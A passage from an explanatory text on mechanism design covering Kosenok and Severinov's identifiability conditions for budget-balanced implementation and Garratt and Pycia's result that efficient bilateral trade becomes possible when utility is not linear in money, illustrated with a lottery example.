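The trade example violates identifiability. If either the buyer or the seller reports at random, all four pairs of reports are equally likely. A designer who observes this pattern can't tell which of them is lying, so she can't decide who should compensate whom.

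Kosenok and Severinov prove that every rule with a non-negative expected surplus can be implemented with a balanced budget and voluntary participation, whatever the agents' values, if and only if the two conditions hold. The designer can then also divide the expected surplus however she likes. If either condition fails, even the efficient rule cannot be implemented this way for some values, though it can for others, as the example with the swapped probabilities shows. Both conditions hold generically if there are at least three agents and none has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. When participation is compulsory, the designer can balance the budget for every implementable rule if and only if a weaker form of identifiability holds.

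### When money is worth more to some than to others

All these results assume that utility is linear in money. Garratt and Pycia (2015) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result depends on this assumption. Suppose a trader of type θ with m units of money has utility (1 + θ)m if she owns the good and m if she doesn't, so the good makes money more enjoyable. The seller starts with 40 and the buyer with 60. They hold a lottery for the good and all the money, which the seller has a 40 per cent chance of winning.

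The outcome does not depend on the reports, so nobody can gain by lying. A seller of type c expects 0.4 × (1 + c) × 100 = 40(1 + c), the same as if he kept the good and his money. A buyer of type v expects 60(1 + v), more than the 60 she started with. The outcome is efficient in that no other outcome or lottery would make one trader better off without hurting the other, because money is always worth more to whoever has the good.

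Garratt and Pycia's general theorem assumes that traders are risk-averse and that a richer trader will pay more for the good. It also assumes that a trader's type has a proportionally larger effect on the value of the good than on the value of money, and that its proportional effect on the value of money is the same at every level of wealth. Under these assumptions, for every initial division of money except possibly one, efficient trade is possible if utility doesn't depend too strongly on the traders' types. In a later version of the paper, they find that efficient trade is also possible if risk aversion, or the effect of wealth on willingness to pay, is large enough.
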